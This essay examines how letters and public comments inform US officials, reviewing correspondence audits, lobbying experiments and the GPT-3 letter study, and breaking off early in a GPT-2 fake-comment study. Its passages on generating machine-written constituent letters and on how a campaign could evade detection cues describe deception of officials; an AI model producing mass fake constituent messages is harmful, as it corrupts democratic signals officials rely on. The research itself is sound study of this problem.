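# When constituents and representatives both use language models: what happens to letters, public comments and the preferences they carry

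## What does a letter or comment tell an official?

In the United States, most of what citizens write to their government between elections goes through two channels. A constituent, meaning a person whom an elected official represents, can send a letter, email or phone message to a legislator's office. Anyone can also send a public comment to a federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), on a regulation it has proposed. Staff in legislators' offices and agencies read and sort the messages and answer at least some of them. Both kinds of message are democratic signals, meaning that an official can learn from them what citizens want, how strongly, or why.

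Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write letters and comments to officials in seconds. They can also sort, summarise and answer the messages officials receive. How much information officials could lose when software does both depends on how much they learned from these messages before.

### Four things in one letter

Suppose a nurse writes two pages to her representative in Congress opposing a bill that would cut money for rural clinics. The office could learn four things from her letter. First, a real person in the district has this bill on her mind. Second, she is against it. Third, she cares enough to spend an evening writing about it, which is evidence of intensity, or how strongly a person feels about an issue, regardless of which side they take. Fourth, when the clinic in her town shut for a month last winter, her patients had to drive seventy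 miles for insulin, which the office may not know.

Other messages carry only some of this information. A form email that the nurse signed with one click would still show that she exists and where she stands, but it would be weak evidence of how strongly she feels and contain nothing new. An unsigned analysis of the clinics' accounts would supply facts but would not show that any constituent holds a view.

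### The letter's path through an office

An office's first step depends on what the writer is asking for. *Congressional Member Office Operations* (Pontius, 2003) lists mail and casework, which is help for individuals in their dealings with the government, as separate functions of a member's office. If the nurse had written about her own late benefit payment, a caseworker would have taken it up with the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Casework in a Congressional Office* (2021), the caseworker cannot force an agency to hurry or to decide in a constituent's favour, but can encourage it to consider the case and can sometimes argue for an outcome. Almost all the value of this kind of message lies in its facts, because the caseworker has to know who the person is and what went wrong, but doesn't need to know how many other people feel the same way.

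Her letter about the bill takes the other route, which worked roughly like this before language models. The office's correspondence software logged emails automatically, and often scans of paper letters too. Someone checked that the address was in the district. An intern or junior aide tagged the message with a topic and perhaps the writer's position. Someone found the stock reply on that topic, or drafted one if none existed, and sent it in the member's name. Every so often the office compiled a mail report, an internal summary of the correspondence it had received.

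Offices did not record everything constituents told them. Abernathy's *Managing constituent correspondence*, a survey of staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014, found that 95 percent of the offices recorded every letter and email, 79 percent recorded phone calls, and only 9 percent entered Facebook messages in their databases. While 89 percent tagged the issue, only 65 percent noted the constituent's position. In the remaining offices, the database would show that the nurse had written about rural clinics but not whether she wanted them to have more or less money.

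The mail reports contained even less information. About half the offices listed only the "top" issues by volume, 34 percent listed every issue, and 17 percent listed none. Only nine offices told Abernathy that their reports gave the split between supporters and opponents. So a representative who relied on the report could easily know that many people had written about clinics that week without knowing what they wanted done.

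The replies gave constituents little information. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices on management, says that House members represent 710,000 people on average and could never write an original reply to each letter. It advises that a response good enough for one person is good enough for others. Its *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics* suggests sorting mail into tiers and answering about 70 percent of it with a shorter, more generic letter that shows the office is listening.

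Staff did not think much was being lost. In LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, a survey of staff in 26 offices, they described logging little more than "Pro/Con" and a bill number for each message, and using the totals to follow rough sentiment. Junior staff called much of the mail misinformed, late, or unrelated to anything the member was working on, and said its value had fallen as advocacy groups made it easier to send. The survey is small, and staff opinion is weak evidence on whether mail changes votes, which experiments can test more directly. But the responses fit Abernathy's figures. The system was built to keep the first of the nurse's four pieces of information, and it often kept the second. Her evening's work and her seventy miles would reach the member only if whoever opened the letter mentioned them to a colleague.

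### Comments on a proposed rule

Congress writes many laws in general terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details through rules, which bind the public much as statutes do. Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the steps. The agency publishes its proposed rule, with its reasons and legal authority, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then takes comments, generally for 30 to 60 days, though the period for a complex rule may be 180 days or more. Afterwards it decides whether to finish the rule, change it or drop it. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final rule with a statement that responds to the major criticisms and explains why it did not choose the alternatives. The procedure does not apply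 to some rules, such as those on internal agency procedures, and an agency can skip it for "good cause", such as an emergency.

The Office of the Federal Register explains that an agency may not base its final rule on whether more comments support it than oppose it. The agency has to reason from the whole record, which includes scientific data and expert opinion as well as comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), two former federal officials whose work included answering comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. In its *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. It asks for data, personal or professional experience, and examples of how the rule would affect the writer.

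The agency does have to answer comments on substance. Levin, in an essay for the Yale Law Journal, explains that for decades courts treated a failure to do so as one sign that a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described answering as a procedural duty under the Act itself, which requires agencies to "consider and respond to significant comments". A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that could change the rule. One new study of a chemical's toxicity can meet that test, while fifty thousand identical statements of dislike may not. The duty also affects who writes at length. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* explains that industry and large environmental organisations, which can afford to sue, often file extensive comments with the EPA. It adds that a final rule rarely differs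 drastically from the proposal.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify the identities they give. This makes sense for an agency that wants facts and arguments, because the accuracy of a toxicity study does not depend on who sends it. It would make no sense for a legislator's office, where staff check the writer's address first.

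In principle, a legislator wants to know that a voter exists, which side the voter takes and how strongly, while an agency wants information it did not have. In practice, comments to agencies can also include opinions. Section 553 of the Act, as printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, allows "written data, views, or arguments". According to a government fact sheet, *Public Comments Make a Difference*, one purpose of comments is to help agencies judge how far affected communities accept or resist a rule. An essay on the site of the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, argues that agencies should take public views and preferences more seriously than they do. So although comments are not votes, a large number of them can matter politically, to the agency's leadership and to the press, even where the number has no legal weight.

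### How many comments a rule usually gets

Most rules attract almost no comments. In November 2026, Marcum and Paine analysed regulations.gov, the website through which most agencies take comments. They counted 62,432 rulemaking dockets (a docket is the public file on one rulemaking) and 19.77 million published comments, an average of about 317 per docket.

Hardly any docket is close to that average. *Public Pressure*, a study of campaigns aimed at federal agencies, covered more than 25,000 proposed rules open for comment between 2005 and 2020. Over a third received no comments, and about another third received ten or fewer. *How Regulatory Comments Have Changed From Obama to Trump*, an older analysis by the data vendor FiscalNote, found a median of three comments per docket under both presidents. The average was ten times higher under Trump because of a handful of enormous dockets.

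The enormous ones nearly always come from a mass comment campaign, an organised drive that produces many identical or similar comments, often from real people. *Public Pressure* found campaigns on just 816 of the 44,774 rulemaking dockets that agencies posted in those years, and those 816 held 99 percent of all comments. The largest, on the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan for power stations, drew almost 4.4 million. The study counted about 58 million comments in total, far more than Marcum and Paine counted over a longer period. Marcum and Paine included only comments that agencies had published, while the larger total probably includes every signature in the bundles that organisations file as a single document. The reported size of a flood can therefore depend on which of the two is counted.

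The number of published comments has also grown. Marcum and Paine put it at about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Dockets with thousands of comments were once rare and are becoming more common, though dockets with 100,000 or more are still unusual. These figures exclude the more than 20 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality, because the agency runs its own comment system.

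Until recently, the public comment count on regulations.gov could be badly wrong. A person who attached a file to a comment could declare that it represented any number of people up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's count. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tried this on a land management docket with 310 comments, and by the next day the site showed more than a million. They were questioning news reports of 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules. In July they suspected that the true number was close to the 50,000 or so comments then posted. By October they had a firmer count of over 164,000, reported in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). That was about a third of the number in the press, but still some 500 times the average docket's count. The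 General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026.

### Who writes

Even an accurate count of the mail doesn't solve the problem of preference aggregation, which means combining many people's wishes into one picture or decision. An election gives each voter one ballot, and a good opinion poll picks people at random, so that it includes those who would never have volunteered a view. Letter writers choose themselves. If 300 people write to a House member against a bill and 20 write in favour, the office has heard from fewer than one in 2,000 of its 710,000 constituents. It knows that at least 300 people dislike the bill enough to write, but it can't conclude that the district opposes the bill by fifteen to one, or even that most of the district opposes it.

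Organisations usually help determine which public comments an official receives. *Public Pressure* attributes over 80 percent of comments to the efforts of 100 advocacy groups. Most commenters supported draft rules under Obama and opposed them under Trump, which the study puts down to the partisan leanings of the groups that mobilised them. Part of that swing must be a real reaction to policy, since the rules changed along with the president, but it is hard to believe that the whole public changed its mind about regulation at the same time.

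*Public Pressure* nonetheless argues that this lopsided mail is informative. Pollsters never ask about many of the questions that agencies settle, and most people who hear of a proposed rule learn of it from a campaign. Messages from people who chose to write are then often the decision maker's only evidence of public preferences. They can also reveal that a minority feels strongly about an issue, which a simple majority vote would hide.

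## Who gets a reply, and do letters change votes?

Outsiders can't easily tell what a legislator's office does with its mail, because the office's database is private and legislators have an incentive to say that every letter matters. But outsiders can see whether the office replies and how the legislator votes, and political scientists have run experiments on both. Dozens of these experiments study replies and only a few study votes. An experiment on replies takes little more than a list of email addresses, while one on votes needs a live bill and usually a campaign willing to leave some legislators uncontacted as a comparison group.

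### One email, two names

Most experiments on replies are audit studies. Researchers send officials messages that are identical except for one feature, such as the sender's name, and usually compare response rates, the share of messages that get a reply. They assign the versions at random, so the groups of officials should be alike in other respects, and a clear difference in response rates is probably due to that feature.

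Butler and Broockman (2011), in *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, set the pattern for this research. In October 2008 they emailed state legislators in 44 states, posing as a man who was trying to register to vote, had heard that the deadline was soon, and wanted to know whom to call. Some legislators got the email from "Jake Mueller" and others from "DeShawn Jackson". Nearly everyone named DeShawn is Black, nearly everyone named Jake is white, and both surnames are among the common surnames that best predict race.

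The email also asked whether the writer had to do anything special to vote in future primary elections. A third of the emails mentioned Democratic primaries, a third Republican primaries, and a third no party. That made six versions, and each legislator received one. To help balance the versions, the researchers grouped legislators by state, chamber, party and whether they were up for re-election, and randomised within each group. They counted any reply that arrived by Election Day.

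Legislators answered 2,747 of the 4,859 emails that got through (56.5 percent). When the email named no party, they answered 60.5 percent of Jake's emails and 55.3 percent of DeShawn's. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred. But with only about 800 emails per name, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points.

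The overall gap hides differences between groups of legislators. These are the response rates for the emails that named no party:

| Legislators | Answered Jake | Answered DeShawn |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| White Republicans | 66.9% | 59.3% |
| White Democrats | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Minority Democrats | 29.4% | 45.9% |

White legislators in both parties favoured Jake by about seven points, and minority Democrats favoured DeShawn by more than sixteen. The second figure is rough because fewer than 200 minority Democrats received these emails. Legislators' race was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern.

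One possible explanation for the gap is party strategy. Black Americans vote overwhelmingly Democratic, so a Republican legislator might guess that Jake is more likely than DeShawn to vote for them. Economists call this statistical discrimination, because the legislator uses race as a stand-in for another trait, here party. If strategy fully explained the gap, the gap should close once the email names a party. Across all legislators, it shrank to a tenth of a point. But Republican legislators still answered DeShawn 4.8 points less often than Jake when the email named a party, compared with 8.1 points when it didn't. Butler and Broockman conclude that strategy explains at most part of the discrimination. They may well be right, but the remaining Republican gap just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this conclusion is less secure than the finding of an overall gap.

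Some differences unrelated to the sender's name were larger. Southern legislators were 8 to 18 points less likely to reply than others with similar districts. Legislators running for re-election were 7 to 9 points more likely to reply than those who were not.

### Forty-one experiments together

By 2016 researchers had run enough of these experiments for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, Costa (2017) found 41 experiments, of which 28 were published and 33 took place in the United States. She left out a Swedish experiment because Swedish law requires officials to answer every request, and almost all did.

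On average, officials answered 53 percent of messages. Rates in individual experiments ranged from 19 percent among American state legislators to 79 percent among German officials. Nineteen of the experiments also measured the quality of replies, such as whether they were helpful or friendly. In those experiments, about 45 percent of messages got a reply that met the standard.

Senders from racial or ethnic minorities were 9.4 points less likely to get an answer. That figure comes from comparing senders across studies that also differed in other ways, such as which officials they contacted. When Costa compared minority senders only with other senders in the same study, the gap fell to 4.6 points, close to the gap that Butler and Broockman found. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of a name alone, although Costa's discussion stresses the larger one. In the American experiments,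 Latino senders were 14.2 points less likely than white senders to get an answer, and Black senders were 7.3 points less likely.

Elected officials answered less often than unelected ones, such as staff in election or housing offices. The gap was 18 points in the main analysis, about 10 points in the American studies alone, and 33 points when each study had its own baseline. The estimates probably vary so much because only seven experiments tested unelected officials. Costa suggests that elected officials may get too much email to answer all of it.

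The evidence on the type of request is weaker, because Costa's two estimates are too far apart to settle whether it matters. An earlier experiment found that legislators answer requests for help more readily than questions about policy, perhaps because a policy answer can offend. In Costa's main analysis, the difference was only 0.3 points. In the analysis with a separate baseline for each study, the reply rate was 25 points higher for requests for help.

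This gap in the evidence matters because most of the mail legislators get is about policy. Costa's *Online Supporting Information for How Responsive are Political Elites?* reports that 34 of the 41 experiments used requests for help and only 7 used questions about policy. It also cites a 2008 survey in which over 91 percent of people who had contacted their representative did so to express an opinion, while under 6 percent wanted help with the federal bureaucracy. Most audit studies therefore don't test how an office would treat a letter like the nurse's two-page letter about the clinic bill.

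### Later audits

Reply rates also vary with the legislator's gender. In a study summarised on the political science site Good Authority, Thomsen and Sanders sent about 6,000 state legislators an email about voter registration in March 2016. Women replied 59 percent of the time and men 55 percent. Women were also more likely to explain how to register, by 40 percent to 34. The pattern held when the researchers excluded replies from staff, and when they looked only at legislatures whose members have no staff. A later audit, *Women Get the Job Done* (2023), also found women more responsive, and found them more likely to show compassion in their replies.

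The racial gap has been less consistent. In January 2020, Rivera-Burgos and Rubio (2023, *Responsiveness to Coethnics and Cominorities*) emailed state legislators under nine names, three that Americans tend to read as white, three as Black and three as Latino. The writer always shared the legislator's party and asked about an internship, campaign work or how to get involved in politics. Legislators answered about 37 percent of the 5,911 emails that arrived.

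Legislators answered Black senders slightly more often than white senders, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They answered Latino senders 3.0 percentage points less often than white senders and 4.6 points less often than Black senders. White legislators in districts with few Latino residents answered white senders 7.7 points more often than Latino senders. Among white legislators in districts with more Latino residents than the median, the gap was zero.

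The 2008 and 2020 experiments differ in too many ways to show that bias against Black senders faded between them. In 2008 legislators had to infer race from the name. In 2020 the email also stated it, and Rivera-Burgos and Rubio point to earlier research suggesting that people show less bias when race is explicit. The overall drop in replies, from 57 percent to 37, is also hard to interpret. It may partly reflect the topic, since the 2008 email asked about registering to vote a few days before the deadline, which is more urgent than the 2020 question about an internship. Thomsen and Sanders also asked about registration, in 2016, and still got a reply more than half the time.

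Schakel, Baumann and colleagues (2024) tested letters closer to those most people write. In *How political and social constituent traits affect the responsiveness of legislators*, they wrote to members of the British, German and Dutch parliaments in late 2020. The sender was worried about the pandemic's economic effects and asked what the member and the party would do about them. They varied the sender's gender, ethnicity, job (cleaner or lawyer) and whether the sender claimed to support the member's party. Lawyers and party supporters did slightly better than cleaners and people who mentioned no party. Ethnicity made no detectable difference.

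The members answered 43 percent of these emails. The researchers scored each reply from one to four, giving one point for arriving and one each for being faster than the median, longer than the median, and responsive to the question. Only 15 percent of the emails got a reply that scored three or more, so about two replies in three missed at least two of the points for speed, length and responsiveness.

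### What a reply is evidence of

A reply shows that the message reached the office and that someone or something there processed it. Differences in reply rates can also show that the content mattered. In the 2008 experiment, Republican legislators were about 4 percentage points more likely to answer a writer interested in Republican primaries than one interested in Democratic primaries, and Democrats favoured their own side by about 5. The party appeared only in the second paragraph of the email, so whoever handled these messages must have read that far and taken the party into account.

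A reply does not show that the legislator read anything. Butler and Broockman note that they tested legislators' email addresses, which staff often manage, and not necessarily the legislators themselves. The median reply they received was about 49 words long. In the European study, interviews with members and their staff indicated that staff answer most emails, though members supervise them closely. An outsider can find it hard to tell a legislator's considered answer from an aide's or from a stock letter.

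This hardly matters for a request for help. If DeShawn asks how to register and an aide sends him the right phone number, the office has done its job. But an office could send the nurse a stock letter thanking her for her views on rural health without recording which side she was on, and many House offices didn't record constituents' positions. An audit study would count that reply as a success, even though the information in her letter was lost.

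A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the legislator may be behind on email or may never have received the message. One Alaska legislator apologised to Jake Mueller for answering late because messages from around the world about Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had flooded the inbox. In the 2020 experiment, spam filters and dead addresses kept about a fifth of the emails from reaching anyone.

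Fictitious senders also cause a problem because they have no real address. In the British part of the European experiment, Schakel and colleagues received 321 replies that only asked for the sender's address. They excluded these replies, which left a British response rate of 45 percent. By rough arithmetic, the rate would have been about two thirds if they had counted them as replies, and about a quarter if they had counted them as non-replies. A real constituent would have passed the address check and might then have received a proper answer, so audits with fictitious senders may understate how well offices treat real constituents.

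Audit studies can still serve their original purpose of testing whether offices treat two kinds of people equally, because the staff, stock letters and spam filters affect both groups' response rates in much the same way. But response rates are a poor measure of whether offices listen. The same caution applies to the experiment that compared officials' replies to human letters with their replies to letters by GPT-3, an early language model.

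### Whether contact changes votes

To find out whether letters and calls affect decisions, researchers need to know how legislators would have voted without them. The cleanest way to estimate this is to persuade a campaign to contact some randomly chosen legislators and leave the others alone until after the vote.

Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, ran two such experiments. The first, published in 2009, tested an email campaign aimed at New Hampshire legislators. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that reviews the evidence, the campaign averaged about three emails per legislator and raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. So few emails may have mattered because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. In his conclusion, which Better Democracy NZ reprints in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan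 calls the effect substantial and suggests that phone calls might work even better.

His second experiment, with Rick Cole, used phone calls (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law that would require public schools to adopt policies against bullying. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A consulting firm then rang people in the chosen districts, read them a short description of the bill, asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it, and put those who agreed straight through to the legislator's office. The callers were real constituents with real opinions, though most of them would presumably not have called that day unprompted.

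Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned to receive none. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most bills that a handful of calls is enough. If so, legislators learned from the first couple of dozen calls that somebody in the district cared about a bill that might otherwise have passed without much notice, and further calls added little. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of extra calls. The effect was slightly weaker in the group assigned 65 calls than in the others, which is probably noise.

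The study's small size also limits confidence in the main result. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so a 12-point effect amounts to fewer than 18 votes. Bergan warns that the bill had an unusually low profile and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it. He expects contacts to have less effect on prominent, polarised issues.

For a member of Congress, unlike a state legislator, 22 calls would be a small part of one morning's contacts. House offices in Abernathy's survey typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week. *Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the state results and estimates that changing one outcome in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages, with a range from 810,000 to 17 million. That calculation assumes each message adds a little to the chance of winning a vote, but in Michigan the first calls seem to have had all the effect. The estimate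 is therefore best read as a guess about scale.

Congressional staff say that messages from constituents influence decisions, though some kinds more than others. In a 2011 Congressional Management Foundation survey, summarised in *Writing Your Representatives*, senior staff ranked visits from constituents first, followed by individual messages, lobbyists and form messages. Most still gave form messages some influence. Staff rated phone calls slightly below letters and emails, the opposite of what Bergan had expected. They are unlikely to tell a surveyor that constituents count for less than lobbyists, so the ranking is more useful for comparing kinds of constituent messages than for comparing constituents with other groups.

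*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which professional lobbyists contacted randomly selected legislators. The experiments found no significant effect on the legislators' positions. *Writing Your Representatives* points out that they involved only three lobbyists, who met each legislator once or twice, while lobbyists usually say that their influence comes from long relationships.

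These null results are compatible with Bergan's two positive results, but they make it harder to treat his as a general rule. Messages from constituents could work where lobbying fails, because they show a legislator that voters are paying attention, while a lobbyist conveys what a client wants. There have been few experiments, each on a single bill or with a few lobbyists, so nobody can say with confidence how often a letter changes a vote. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a few messages can matter in a small legislature on a bill that hasn't yet received much attention.

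### What officials believe about their districts

A letter can only improve a decision if it tells the official something true. Researchers can test how much officials already know by giving them good information and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson describe an experiment in New Mexico. In the summer of 2008 the governor called a special session of the legislature to consider a set of spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their district than those who didn't receive the results.

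No constituent wrote a letter in this experiment, but its results are still evidence about how well the mail informs legislators. A legislator who already knew what the district thought would have had no reason to change course on seeing the survey. So letters, calls, meetings and the news had left many of these legislators unsure or wrong about their constituents' views on a matter they were about to decide. They also seem to have cared about those views, since they acted on them once they saw the survey.

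Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online dashboard of opinion among their own constituents, drawn from a large national survey. Despite repeated attempts to reach them, only 11 percent opened it. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

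The New Mexico experiment measured votes, and the dashboard experiment measured beliefs. The New Mexico legislators also got figures on proposals they were about to vote on, while the dashboard covered national issues on which many legislators had presumably taken a side long before. I doubt this explains the whole difference in results, but it fits Bergan's expectation that contact matters most where positions are still open.

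Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate how many of their constituents supported particular policies, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Across nine issues, politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans did so more than Democrats, even within the same district.

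Broockman and Skovron suggest that mail may be one cause of these errors, so more mail might not correct them, as it might if they were random. In the years they studied, Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators, above all Republican ones. A legislator who judged the district by the people who got in touch would have thought it more conservative than it was. This evidence is correlational, and donors, party activists or the news could also have misled politicians.

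Simple arithmetic shows how easily it could happen. Suppose that a share *p* of a district supports a bill, that a fraction *a* of the supporters write to the legislator, and that a fraction *b* of the opponents do. The share of the mail in favour of the bill is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If a district splits evenly on a bill and supporters are twice as likely to write as opponents, two thirds of the mail will favour the bill. The share will be the same if only 40 percent of the district supports the bill but supporters are three times as likely to write. From that share alone, the legislator can't tell whether the district is evenly split or mostly opposed.

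To estimate the district's opinion from the mail, the office would need to know how much more likely one side was to write than the other. Offices don't measure this, and the ratio changes from issue to issue depending on who is angry and which groups are running a campaign. A survey avoids the problem, which is why the New Mexico legislators could learn something from one that they had not learned from their mail.

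Correspondence was already a weak signal before language models could write a letter. About half the people who wrote to officials got an answer, often a brief one, which was poor evidence that anybody had taken in their view. A few dozen calls could apparently draw a state legislator's attention to an obscure bill and sometimes win a vote. But the mail was a bad guide to the balance of opinion in a district, and some legislators who relied on it may have ended up with a less accurate view of what their constituents wanted.

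## Can officials tell AI-written letters from human ones?

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran an audit study that varied whether a student or a language model wrote each letter. They used GPT-3, which was among the best models available then but is now long out of date, so the results describe how officials responded to the machine writing of that year. The data don't prove that politicians can't spot AI letters, though journalists and researchers still cite the experiment as proof.

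### The GPT-3 experiment

Kreps and Kriner describe their design in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing advocacy letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave GPT-3 the student letters as examples and asked it for new ones, with requests as short as "write a right-wing letter on gun control". There were 12 examples, one for each side of each issue, according to a Cornell news release, Blackwood (2023), *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*. GPT-3 produced 100 letters for each side of each issue, 1,200 in total.

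According to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the researchers first called about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email they got, so that their own messages would not look like spam. They made up senders' names from lists of common first names and surnames. A program then sent an email every other day, with the author and the political slant assigned at random. It sent 32,398 emails, four or five per legislator. Kreps and Kriner put the number of legislators at roughly 7,200, and Gothamist puts it at more than 7,100.

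Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the letters written by students and 15.4 percent of those written by GPT-3. With about 16,000 letters of each kind, a 1.9-point gap would very rarely occur by chance. By rough calculation, the true gap was between one and three points.

The results differed by issue. On gun control and health care, legislators answered GPT-3's letters and the students' letters at almost the same rate. On education, they answered GPT-3's letters more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their response rate was about four percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters.

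### How much the replies reveal

The overall gap looks small because legislators answered so few letters, whether students or GPT-3 wrote them. The response rate for GPT-3's letters was 11 percent lower than the rate for students' letters. In Butler and Broockman's 2008 experiment, emails from DeShawn Jackson got 9 percent fewer replies than emails from Jake Mueller when they named no party. Political scientists read that gap as evidence that legislators noticed the name and acted on it, so it would be odd to read the proportionally larger gap for GPT-3 as evidence that legislators noticed no difference between the letters.

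The close results on single issues are also uncertain. If the program divided the emails evenly, each issue had only about 2,700 letters of each kind, and the estimate for one issue could be off by two percentage points in either direction. Legislators could have penalised GPT-3's letters on gun control as much as they did overall without the experiment detecting it, and GPT-3's lead on education may also be noise.

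A more basic problem is that staff can recognise a machine's letter and answer it anyway. Ignoring a real voter is a worse mistake than sending a stock reply to a fake one. Suppose staff recognised a share *r* of GPT-3's letters, and answered the recognised ones at *c* times the rate at which they answered the rest. If the letters were otherwise equally worth answering, and staff never mistook a student for a machine, then

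15.4 = 17.3 × (1 − *r*(1 − *c*))

We can't tell from the response rates alone how many of GPT-3's letters staff recognised as AI-written, because that depends on how often they answered the ones they recognised. If they never answered them, they recognised 11 percent of GPT-3's letters. If they answered them half as often as other letters, they recognised 22 percent. If they answered them only 11 percent less often, they could have recognised all of them.

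GPT-3 wrote a letter supporting gun rights that introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. One legislator wrote back in agreement, asked whether the name really was Rebecca, and suggested meeting in person. In the data, this counts as an answered AI letter, just as it would if nobody had noticed anything strange.

Other replies were warmer. One legislator thanked "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, for urging support for wider access to reproductive health care. The legislator may well have believed Margaret was real, but correspondence software can also insert a name and a topic into a stock letter, and an office could now have a language model write the reply.

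The experiment did not measure whether any letter changed a legislator's opinion or vote. Kreps and Kriner were fairly careful in their own summary, describing the AI letters as "almost as credible" as the human ones. Others have made stronger claims. Gothamist reported that the legislators couldn't tell the difference, and Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, cite the experiment as showing that legislators largely cannot tell the letters apart.

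### Names, places and plain speech

After the experiment, several legislators told the researchers how they pick out fake mail. Some looked for signs that the writer lived in the district, such as local place names. Some had districts so small that an unfamiliar name alone made them suspicious. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a legislator from a less affluent district said that constituents there "write like they talk", so the formal AI letters looked like spam or mail from elsewhere.

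Most of these cues show that the writer is an outsider, and a person in another state would fail the same checks as a machine. The Cornell students were outsiders too, and both kinds of letter were sent under invented names. Legislators who relied on local knowledge would therefore have ignored both, lowering both response rates without changing the gap between them. Because the experiment compared two kinds of fake constituent, it provides little evidence of how well an office can tell a fake constituent from a real one.

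Local knowledge also helps less in a bigger district. A US House district typically has more than 700,000 people, so no aide could know everyone's surname. A campaign could get around the cues too. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that someone with bad intentions could take names from a voter database. Current models can mention a nearby town or write in a casual style if the user asks.

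### Objections to the experiment

Kreps and Kriner did not ask the legislators for consent, and some objected when they found out. Daniel Linville, who chairs the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, complained that the researchers would not answer his questions. Erick Erickson took up his case in a newspaper column, *Probably needs to be a law* (The Inter-Mountain, 2023), and called the legislators victims. He points out that many state legislators share a small staff or handle their own mail alongside a day job. If each email took two minutes to read and file, the experiment used about 1,080 hours of their time.

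Erickson's column also gets the design wrong. He writes that AI generated all the letters and that students copied some of them out by hand. Students composed about half of them, and the researchers sent everything by email. The New Republic's article, by a former congressman, prints the openings of two letters on gun control and attributes them the opposite way from Kreps and Kriner, so one of the two accounts mislabels a student's letter as GPT-3's.

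The researchers had put the design through an extra ethics review. Afterwards they told some of the legislators what they had done, according to Gothamist, or all of them, according to the New Republic. Times Higher Education's *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* defends such studies and notes that professional codes allow research without consent if it needs deception and does minimal harm. *Ethics of Using Public Officials As Field Experiment Subjects* adds that answering the public is part of an official's job, so the knowledge gained may be especially valuable. But its author, who has run such an experiment, also asks whose resources the research uses.

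In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato (2018) asked scholars and members of the public to judge hypothetical experiments. Both groups reacted badly to deception and lack of consent.

The researchers probably had to deceive legislators to see how offices handle ordinary mail, since a legislator who knew about the study would have looked for fakes. They had less need for deception to find out whether staff can recognise AI writing. They could have asked willing aides to sort letters into human-written and AI-written, which would have taken less of legislators' time and measured recognition directly.

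### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether members of the public, rather than officials, could tell AI-written comments from human ones. In October 2019 Idaho was asking the federal government for permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the government was taking comments through Medicaid.gov. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's.

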